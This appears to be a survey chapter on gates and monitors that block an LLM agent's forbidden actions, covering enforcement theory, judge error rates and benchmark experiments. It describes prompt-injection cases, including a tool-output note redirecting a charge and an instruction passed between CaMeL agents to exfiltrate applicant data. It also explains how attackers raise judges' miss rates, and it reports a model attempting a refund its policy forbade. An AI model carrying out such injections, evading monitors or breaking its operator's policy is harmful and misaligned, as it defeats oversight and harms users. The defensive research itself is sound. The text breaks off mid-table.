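$\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of policies that a "register automaton" can recognise. This machine has a finite set of states, a few slots for data such as the logged-in user's name, and counters, including one for each recipient. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests it can run on the stored data and counters. $\Pi$ is a list of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside, such as whether a text contains private data. For this theorem, Ray assumes that these facts are always correct.

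One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would move the automaton into a bad state. Blocking is always safe here because an action that never happens can't complete a bad prefix.

For the other direction, suppose $P$ is not a safety property. Then some forbidden endless trace has no bad prefix, so at every point along it the agent could still end up complying. If the agent proposes that trace one action at a time, the gate's input at each step is the same as in some compliant run, and transparency requires the gate to allow that run. The gate therefore allows every action, and so allows the whole forbidden trace.

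### A payment followed by a confirmation

Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An accounts department might ask for such a policy. Suppose the assistant proposes its first payment.

1. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone. The assistant may never propose a confirmation, in which case the policy fails and the gate has nothing left to block. The gate is not sound.
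2. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an assistant that was about to confirm it. That assistant would have complied with the policy, so the gate is not transparent.
3. If the gate substitutes something else, such as a draft payment, it has again altered a compliant run. If the substitute is just as good as the payment, it moves the money, and the gate is back at step 1.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because no finite trace is conclusive. An edit automaton avoids the problem by holding the payment until it receives the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the assistant confirms the payment before the bank makes it.

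A different rule could still help the accounts department. Schneider's paper describes a similar case, in which a customer pays for a service that the provider might not deliver. The enforceable rule forbids the provider from doing anything else until it has served the customer. Similarly, the gate could refuse any further payment by the assistant until the previous one is confirmed. This rule is a safety property, and a gate with one bit of memory can enforce it. It leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but that payment may stay unconfirmed forever if the assistant stops.

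Ray proves no separate result for escalation. If the approver never lets a bad action through, approval works like a safe substitution and the theorem still applies. The theorem offers no guarantee if the approver might miss a bad action, for example because of fatigue.

### Whether a cap can ever fire

Someone who writes a policy would like to check before using it that its rules can block something, since a typing error could keep a cap from ever taking effect. This is a basic check, but whether a computer can do it depends on what the rules do with their counters.

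If a policy has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine in every case whether the policy will ever fire. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray turns an arbitrary program into a policy that the agent violates only if the program halts, so a tool that could determine whether this policy ever fires would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The gate still works, because it only has to process the next action, not all possible futures.

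Ordinary caps and quotas avoid this difficulty. Ray identifies a class of policies for which the check is possible, and it includes spending caps per recipient, quotas per day, logging in before access, and no sending after revocation. Two facts make the check manageable:

- A total that only grows never comes back under its cap. With a cap of 1,000, the checker can treat 1,001 and 50,000 as the same value, "over", which leaves a finite number of cases.
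- Each recipient has a separate total that doesn't affect the others. If any recipient can ever break the cap, one can do so alone, so the checker needs to examine only one imaginary recipient, however many the assistant really pays.

The check belongs to the complexity class PSPACE, so its memory use stays manageable as the policy gets longer, although its running time may not. Enforcement takes much less computation because the gate only looks up one recipient and compares one sum for each action.

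To stay within this class, a cap should use totals that only grow, with a new counter for each day instead of a reset. Each total should be compared with a fixed number, not another total, which rules out "spend no more on travel than on supplies". If a refund lowers the day's total, the rule no longer belongs to the class. Counting refunds in a second growing total doesn't help, because the rule then has to compare the two totals, and comparisons between counters can restore all the power that caused the original problem.

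Ray's result suggests that Dogwood need not lose formal analysis for simple caps, at least for checking whether a rule can ever fire.

### When the judge can be wrong

The theorem assumes that the facts in $\Pi$ are correct. The privacy policy depends on a judge that is sometimes mistaken, so no gate can enforce it exactly. The question is then how many mistakes of each kind the owner has to accept.

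Suppose the judge gives each email a risk score and the gate blocks every email at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false blocks. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible trade-off in 1933, for statistical tests in general. For each piece of evidence $i$ that the judge might see, compute the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(i) = \frac{\Pr(i \mid \text{forbidden})}{\Pr(i \mid \text{permitted})},$$

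and block the actions with the highest ratios first, until the miss rate falls to the level the owner will tolerate. No other rule that uses the same evidence achieves that miss rate with fewer false blocks. (At the boundary, the rule may have to flip a coin.) Plotting the lowest false-block rate against each miss rate gives the Neyman-Pearson frontier.

Ray checks the formulas with an artificial judge. Its scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for permitted actions and another centred on 2.5 for forbidden ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The frontier for that judge is as follows.

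| Tolerated miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 1% | 43% |

Cutting the miss rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent means blocking another tenth of all harmless emails. Choosing a better threshold or adding a second program that processes the same score can't change that. Only giving the judge better evidence can, such as the earlier conversation as well as the email. Extra evidence never worsens the best possible rule, although it may well make a particular language model less accurate.

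Even good rates add up over many actions. Take a much better judge, with a false-block rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 2 per cent. (With bell curves, this would need centres about 3.7 apart instead of 2.5.) Suppose the assistant proposes 200 actions in a day, 2 of them forbidden. The expected number of false blocks is

$$198 \times 0.05 \approx 10,$$

and if the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

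$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^2 \approx 4\%.$$

With only two forbidden actions a day, it hardly matters whether the judge's misses are independent. If it tends to miss both or neither, the probability that at least one gets through is between 2 and 4 per cent. The rarity of forbidden actions matters more, because it means that about 10 of the 12 or so actions the gate blocks each day are harmless. An owner who reviews the blocks may therefore stop reading them. Over 250 working days, about 10 of the 500 forbidden actions get through.

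Those figures assume that forbidden actions occur at a steady, low rate, but an attacker can make them frequent. If prompt injection gets the assistant to propose 200 forbidden actions, and the errors are again independent, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98 per cent.

### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

Nobody knows the exact miss rate of a real judge, but the owner can choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Ray adapts a statistical method called conformal risk control. The owner collects $n$ examples of forbidden actions, has the judge score them, and picks a tolerated probability $\delta$ that a run of $H$ actions contains a miss. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score among the examples, where

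$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor.$$

For example, for a single action, with $\delta$ at 5 per cent and 19 examples, $k = 1$, so the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring example. A new forbidden action passes only if it scores below all 19. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it passes at most one time in 20. The guarantee does not depend on how good the judge is.

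With 18 examples, the new action would come last one time in 19, which is slightly more than 5 per cent, so no score among the examples is low enough. The formula gives $k = 0$, which Ray defines as blocking everything. This satisfies the certificate, which limits only misses, because a gate that blocks everything never misses. The same loophole allows Schneider's monitor that forbids all actions. An assistant could therefore have a certified miss rate below 5 per cent and be unable to send email.

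Longer runs need many more examples, because the method divides the tolerated risk among all the actions. For a 5 per cent risk over a run of 20 actions, the owner needs at least 399 examples of forbidden actions to avoid blocking everything. For a run of 200 actions, the minimum is 3,999, and few companies have that many. Calibrating on whole recorded runs avoids the division, but future runs must then resemble the recorded ones as a whole. At the 5 per cent level, all 23 judges in Ray's main test blocked everything.

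The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Attackers break the assumption behind it altogether, since they write text to look unlike the examples. If an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by at most $\eta$ per action, the bound on the risk for the whole run becomes

$$\min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5 per cent and 20 actions, an attacker who adds one percentage point to the miss rate raises the bound to 25 per cent. Adding five points raises it to 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything. The owner can compensate with a stricter threshold, but only if $\eta$ has a proven upper limit below $\delta/H$, which here is a quarter of a percentage point. Testing a few known attacks doesn't prove such a limit, because it shows only that $\eta$ is at least as large as the increase caused by the worst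 attack tried.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

A blocked agent may give up, ask its owner or try another route, but the theory described so far treats the agent's proposals as unaffected by blocking.

Recorded traces are therefore a poor guide to how a gate will perform. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents, A and B, that each take two steps. Each agent's first action is forbidden one time in ten, and the judge gives every action the same score, so the scores don't distinguish forbidden actions from harmless ones. If the gate allows the first action, both agents always do something harmless next, so recordings made without a gate are identical for A and B. If the gate blocks the first action, A still does something harmless, but B proposes a new action that is forbidden half the time.

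An owner who wants to stop every harmful action has to block the first step of both agents, and 90 per cent of the time that step is harmless. With A, the gate doesn't need to block anything after that. With B, it has to block the second step too, which raises the average number of harmless actions blocked from 0.9 to 1.4. The owner can't tell which agent they have from recordings alone, however many there are. To find out, they have to run the agent again with the gate on. When Ray did this with a real agent, a few attacks succeeded only with the gate on.

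A gate may also block fewer harmless actions if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. Ray calculates the effect exactly for a small model in which a blocked agent tries once more. The second attempt always gets the same low score, but it is actually forbidden 60 per cent of the time if the first attempt scored high and 2 per cent if the first scored low. At a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, a gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless actions per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

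Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a structured plan, which software verifies against the policy before any tool runs. When the gate later blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to help decide what to do instead. On the paper's benchmarks, the average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, with no violations of the written policies.

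### Shields for learned controllers

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, worked on much the same problem before language models became agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a component called a shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the choice afterwards and replaces it if it is unsafe. Like Ray's gate, the shield must prevent every violation of a safety property and interfere only when necessary.

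A shield has one task that the assistant's gate doesn't. Blocking an email is always safe under the assistant's policies, because doing nothing breaks none of them. A car heading for a cliff has no such option, and by the time the next metre is the forbidden one, braking is useless. The shield therefore has to plan ahead. (Aircraft with backup controllers have to deal with the same problem.)

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres,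 even though the tank has not overflowed.

Software finds such limits by treating control as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves it can and the controller has to avoid the forbidden states forever. The shield permits exactly the actions after which the controller can still win. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the result is correct and minimally restrictive, whatever the learner does. In the version that replaces unsafe actions, the learner needs no information about the shield. It may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

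The proof assumes a known model of the environment, here the limits on how fast water flows. The model can be crude, but it has to include everything that might happen. If 3 litres per second came through the pipe, the tank could overflow and the theorem would still be true, because the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller. Engineers can measure the flow through a pipe, but nobody has a comparable model of how suppliers, banks and strangers respond to an assistant's emails. This is a good reason to limit such agents with rules like caps, where blocking is safe and the gate doesn't have to predict anything. Without prediction, though, the gate protects only one step at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a gap between the safety of single actions and the safety of whole tasks, which no current system closes reliably at scale.

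Combining safety with minimal interference also depends on tolerating no risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combination can be impossible once the owner accepts some probability of harm. Its example amounts to a coin toss that puts the agent in one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one. If the owner accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, an agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is not. When the agent tries to take the fatal door in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. To guarantee safety, the shield has to forbid the fatal door in at least one room, so it interferes with an agent that would have taken the fatal door only in that room and was therefore within the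 limit.

### What the proofs take for granted

A proof about a gate applies only to the policy as written. Schneider's rule against sending after a file read works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send something, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the definition omits calendar invitations, an assistant that can't email a document might still send it in an invitation, even though the proof is valid.

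The proof also depends on what the gate can observe. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may fail to enforce a policy if it cannot observe a fact the policy relies on. To enforce the daily cap, the gate must know who each recipient is. If it identifies recipients by account number, a supplier with two accounts can receive 2,000 in a day under a cap of 1,000, even though the gate applies the cap correctly to each account.

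## Experiments with rule-based gates

A proof can show that a gate follows its policy, but researchers need experiments to measure how often an agent would break the policy without the gate and how much ordinary work the gate prevents.

### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks in a simulated workplace. Several teams use τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline, or its successor τ²-bench, which adds a telecom company. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a policy document in ordinary English that covers matters such as who may cancel a flight. Another language model plays the customer.

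The researchers turn part of the policy into rules for a gate, then run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. They count the forbidden calls that took effect and the tasks the agent completed. A task usually counts as completed if the final database matches the correct one. Some teams also count false blocks or measure the delay the gate adds. Security benchmarks add an attacker and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

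### Code, household robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, their language of triggers, checks and enforcements, in three settings.

In the first experiment, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories such as copying sensitive files. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues report over 90 per cent. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs that didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for, so the rules had nothing to detect. Without those two categories, the share is 333 of 364, or 91 per cent. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and approved 58 of them (coincidentally the same number) as harmless, so about one escalation in six was unnecessary.

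The second setting was a simulated household robot given instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything missing from a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous scenarios by itself.

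In the third test, AgentSpec controlled a self-driving system in eight scenarios where the car had previously broken a traffic law or got stuck. The car passed all eight. The rules came from an earlier project on repairing those failures, so the test mainly confirms that AgentSpec can express and run those rules.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the code tests by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. An owner who has to guess the risks in advance will probably miss more of them than these rules did. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, so the delay is not a concern.

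### Rules about order, checked while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. One of its rules lets the agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order belongs to that customer. Most gates wait for a complete tool call. Agent-C starts earlier:

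1. As the model writes a call, Agent-C reads the unfinished text as a proposed action.
2. It looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. A logic solver checks whether the trace, with this action added, could still satisfy the rules.
4. If not, Agent-C goes back and has the model write something else, with a penalty on the choices that led to the violation.
5. If the model runs out of attempts, an error message replaces the call.

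Going back within a call requires the probabilities of every possible next word, which commercial providers don't reveal, so with their models Agent-C throws away the whole call and requests another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that allows both methods, completed 42 per cent of the shop tasks when Agent-C went back within the call, compared with 37 per cent when it threw the call away. Going back also used about 40 per cent less output.

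Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one, the customer insists on a PayPal refund for an order paid by card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. Across all 17 tasks, Agent-C reduced how often the agent fully carried out the forbidden request from 29 per cent of the time to zero with Sonnet 4.5, and from 4 per cent to zero with GPT-5.

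On ordinary shop tasks, Agent-C raised the completion rate from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, and from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent for the open model Qwen3-32B. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 38 per cent of the shop tasks, so it could not have scored above 38 however many customers it served correctly. The gain in completion therefore partly double-counts the gain in compliance. Agent-C also raised Qwen3-32B's average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

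The same experiments compared Agent-C with AgentSpec. With AgentSpec's gate in place, the Qwen3 models followed the rules in 65 to 86 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 100 per cent under Agent-C. Some of the gap may come from how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, since an AgentSpec check can be any Python function, including one that looks up who owns an order.

### LeanGuard and the count of violations

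*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents 45 rules for the shop, airline and telecom policies, written in Lean, the proof language that Tether's developers also used. It proves that the gate allows a call only if the rules permit it and all the necessary facts are available. In one example, a note hidden in a tool's output instructs the agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account.

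The team ran five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of the 1,390 runs, and with it they made none.

The gate stopped 1,702 calls in the two sets of guarded runs, far more than 33, which includes only calls that both took effect and changed something. The 1,702 include attempts to read records too early, repeated attempts at the same action, and 551 calls that did not fit the agent's tools, most of them from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone.

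The count of zero violations is close to guaranteed, because Sankar and colleagues define a violation as a call that the Lean policy denies, and the gate blocks exactly those calls. The result confirms that the software works and that no call bypassed it, but it doesn't measure whether the 45 rules cover everything in the English policy. Agent-C's perfect scores have the same explanation.

Sankar and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge each run against the full English policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of runs without the gate and 5.6 per cent with it, so by this measure violations fell by less than half. An audit of 88 flagged runs from a second version of the gate found requirements that the Lean rules didn't cover, but also mistakes by the judge. For example, the judge had flagged 18 roaming activations that were correct because the customer's line was abroad. The true rate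 of remaining violations is unknown but probably not zero.

The success rate of attacks is another measure that doesn't depend on the gate's own rules. Sankar and colleagues used the security benchmark DTap to test direct prompt injection, in which the attacker instructs the agent as its user, and indirect injection, in which the instructions are in material the agent reads. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of indirect attacks from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. However, the agent in these tests was allowed to read data but not change it. Most attacks require changing data, but so do many legitimate tasks, and the success rate of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

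Telecom was the exception, because its legitimate tasks rarely required changes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and the agents still completed about 75 per cent of ordinary tasks. The gate was much less effective against attacks whose harm lies in what the agent writes to the user. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30 per cent of runs with the gate and 41 per cent without it.

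### Verified plans with a monitor

He and colleagues tested Soteria, which combines verified plans with a gate, on 207 tasks with four models and measured the effect of each part separately. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, an unverified plan led to 27 violations. Verifying the plan and building it from reusable, pre-checked parts reduced violations only to 22, because the model didn't always follow the plan and some plans never passed every check. The gate reduced violations to zero. The agent completed 62 per cent of tasks with or without the gate, but without it only 38 per cent were free of violations.

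Agents seem to finish more tasks because of the planning. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 per cent of the shop tasks by itself, 90.4 per cent with Soteria, and 44.7 per cent with AgentSpec, which has no plan to fall back on after a block.

Planning also helps with liveness properties, which a gate can't enforce alone. One benchmark requires an agent to read back any file it writes. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this read, and it checks for unmet obligations when the agent finishes.

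Planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. Conversations are particularly expensive because Soteria makes a new plan after each customer message. On 43 long tasks with files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent without Soteria and 18.6 per cent with it, although it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without Soteria.

### CaMeL's fixed plan and tagged data

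Soteria's agent can still depart from its plan after reading a tool's result. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, it can't. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a system with two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that contains every action the agent may take. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the owner asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the program might be:

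```
invoice = read_email("latest invoice")
account = quarantined_model("find the account number", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("find the amount", invoice)
transfer(account, amount)
```

A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a second transfer, because the program was written before the invoice was read. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The interpreter that runs the program therefore tags each value with its origin and checks the tags before each tool call. `account` is tagged as coming from an email, and a policy can forbid transfers to such accounts.

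CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two attacks succeeded, but neither undermined CaMeL's central idea. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded. The other was a scoring error that occurred because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the text the benchmark searched for.

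Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger loss of performance. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival design, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. The average completion rate for ordinary tasks was 24.9 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent without a defence, and each run used more than three times as much text.

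Some of that loss comes from weak models that can't write a working program. In the *CapLite* tests, 68 per cent of one model's runs ended without a program that would execute. Within the Gemma 4 family, this failure rate fell from 22.9 per cent for the smallest model to 3.3 per cent for the largest.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks, with each agent in a team running its own copy. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points even for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when it was too late to add one.

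Those figures also don't measure how much checking tags reduces task completion, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares results with and without the policies. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With them on, every attack failed, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The fixed program also offered less protection than expected when a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and whoever wrote the file could choose which tool ran.

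Teams of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, all running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another summarised it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker's instruction in the database passed into the summary and then into the third agent's orders. Because the third agent treated its orders as trusted, it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers closed the gap by sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel.

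### Why a gate can raise task success

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in several of these experiments, including tasks in which the agent broke a rule. The last two rows come from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), in which blocking an agent's bad actions made it more successful.

| Gate | Agent and tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot, safe tasks | 58.6 | 54.3 |
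| LeanGuard | Five Qwen models, customer service | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| LeanGuard, reading only | Five Qwen models, ordinary DTap tasks | 53.1 | 12.5 |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| CaMeL | 15 open models, AgentDojo | 59.4 | 24.9 |
| Four simple checks | GPT-4o-mini, airline | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| Similar checks | Eight shop tasks | 62.5 | 57.8 |

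Reddy and colleagues used four short programs, without plans or proofs, to compare a proposed change with the airline's database and policy. The gates improved results because the benchmark's cancellation tool checks that a booking exists, but not that the policy allows the customer to cancel it. If the agent cancels a booking against policy, the tool reports success, the agent tells the customer that the cancellation went through, and the final database is wrong. These silent errors made up 78 per cent of the failures. When a gate refuses the cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent still has a chance to respond correctly, sometimes by refusing the customer's request.

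Consistent with this explanation, success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be chance. In a second set of 750 runs with the gate and 750 without, the overall gain was 12.3 points, compared with 12.4 in the first. The agent also became more reliable, completing 26 per cent of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8 per cent.

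Nearly all the benefit came from one check, on whether a customer may cancel. In an audit, all 161 of its blocks were correct. In one task the customer lied about the facts to get a forbidden cancellation, and versions of the agent without gates succeeded at most once in 16 attempts. With the gates, which consult the database and ignore what the customer claims, the agent succeeded all 16 times. A block doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. In another task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed every time.

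In the shop, the tools themselves reject many forbidden changes and return an error, so a gate adds little. The small loss there came mostly from a programming mistake that blocked corrected attempts. Having few errors to prevent may also explain why LeanGuard slightly lowered success on a closely related benchmark. Airline tasks made up less than a fifth of its tests, and without a gate its agents made forbidden changes in only about 2 per cent of runs, whereas Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked something in 33 per cent of theirs. When there are few errors to prevent, interrupting the agent is likely to do more harm than good.

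The results also depend on the scoring. The benchmark treats a forbidden cancellation as a failed task, so blocking one can count as a success. A company that measured only whether customers got what they asked for might count the same block as a failure.

### Refusals that name the broken rule

Reddy and colleagues' gates returned a reason with every refusal, so some of their gain may have come from the explanation rather than the block. Sankar and colleagues tested this. In one set of runs, LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run. In another, it also identified the rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange.

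The explanation reduced pointless repetition, and blocked calls across the five models fell from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered more often, meaning they met the missing requirement and then completed the action. Recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of the actions the gate had refused. Recovery was still rare, partly because some requests were forbidden whatever the agent did.

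The effect on completed tasks is less certain, because the rise in success from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent could be due to chance. Success improved for four models and fell for the largest, from 75.9 to 71.2 per cent. The explanations can't be the main cause of that fall, because 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model completed only with bare refusals involved no refusal in the runs with explanations.

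When a gate refuses a call, it could also suggest one that would pass. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refused calls through a program that searches for a small permitted change. The program found a provably acceptable correction for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method rather than a different one. The agents never received the suggestions, so their effect on success is unknown. In the few cases where an agent later found the same correction itself, it usually completed the task.

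These tests used customer-service tasks, not attackers, so they don't measure how much an explanation helps a hijacked agent get around the rule.

### Stronger models and messier policies

Many of these experiments used weak models. LeanGuard's experiments used models from a single family, with at most 27 billion parameters, and Reddy and colleagues' main result comes from GPT-4o-mini, a budget model. Stronger models resist the standard attacks much better. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. A gate could reduce the last two rates only slightly, if at all, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

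Ordinary policy errors have been more persistent. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18 per cent of He and colleagues' airline tasks. GPT-5.2 triggered Reddy and colleagues' checks in 43 of 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the gates, but the team has not repeated that test. For capable models, the better-supported reason to use simple rules is therefore that they catch mistakes.

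The policies are also easier to enforce than most companies' would be. It took He and colleagues only a few hours per benchmark to translate the written policy into 24 to 41 formulas, and the database contained the facts needed to evaluate them. A real refund policy may depend on whether a complaint is reasonable, or on an exception that a manager agreed to by phone. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that a program can check and tasks that tempt agents to break them. They found none, so their main result rests on the same 50 airline tasks for which they wrote the gates.

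Experts made mistakes even with these tidy policies. Reddy and colleagues' check on baggage blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found and corrected rules that were missing or wrongly written. A company would have to make such corrections after its agent had already acted under the faulty rules.

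## Experiments with checks that can be wrong

The gates in the customer-service tests mostly compared a database record with a written rule. A judge interprets the meaning of a text and can misread an action. A fixed rule can also fail to express what its author meant. Researchers have measured both kinds of error and found that neither is rare.

### How a model judges an action

In the simplest design, the gate sends the proposed action to a second language model, the judge, which scores it. Ray asked each judge for a whole number from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly unsafe), and the gate blocked any action that scored at or above a threshold. An unreadable answer counted as 50. A gate with a threshold of 70 would therefore fail open, allowing the action when the judge's answer was unreadable.

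Two early designs gave the model a more structured task. In *GuardAgent* (2024), a guard agent plans how to check another agent's action, then writes and runs a short program to do it. The guard agent was over 98 per cent accurate on a benchmark about access to healthcare data and over 83 per cent accurate on one about web agents. At each step, *ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts facts from the agent's output, retrieves the rules that concern those facts and generates code to check each rule. It then uses probabilistic inference to combine the results into a decision.

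Code makes the last part of the check more reliable, but a model still supplies the facts. If the model records that an email contains no private data when the email mentions a neighbour's chemotherapy, the code will apply the privacy rule correctly and still allow it.

### Twenty-three judges on the same test

Ray compared 23 judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5, on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each judge was measured by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen user request, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models did not reliably do better. None was clearly better than Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model that reached 0.81, although a difference of 0.1 could easily go undetected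 in a test of this size.

Keeping the miss rate low meant blocking many ordinary requests. Ray used conformal risk control to set each judge's threshold on half of the items, then measured the errors on the other half. With only half of the 35 forbidden examples available for setting the threshold, every judge blocked everything at a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1 per cent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary requests. At 20 per cent, it missed about 14 per cent of the attackers' goals, though with so few examples the true figure could be as high as 26 per cent.

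These judges had less information than a judge in a working gate would. They saw only the instructions, without the preceding conversation, and an instruction to pay a certain account can be legitimate if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from an email. Ray tested the effect of the source separately with 123 pairs of tool calls. Each pair had the same action and text, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model never distinguished them. Context therefore helps only if the judge is good enough to use it. The pairs were artificial, so the 116 is not an accuracy rate for real work.

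A judge built for one kind of harm may do poorly on another. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, caught 85 per cent of the violations in a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, but only 54 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks. Its false-block rate was roughly 10 per cent in both cases. Judges in general do worse when someone has crafted the input to mislead them.

### What happened when the judges ran in a gate

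Ray then put judges in front of a small agent and ran it through 949 AgentDojo episodes with each gate.

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
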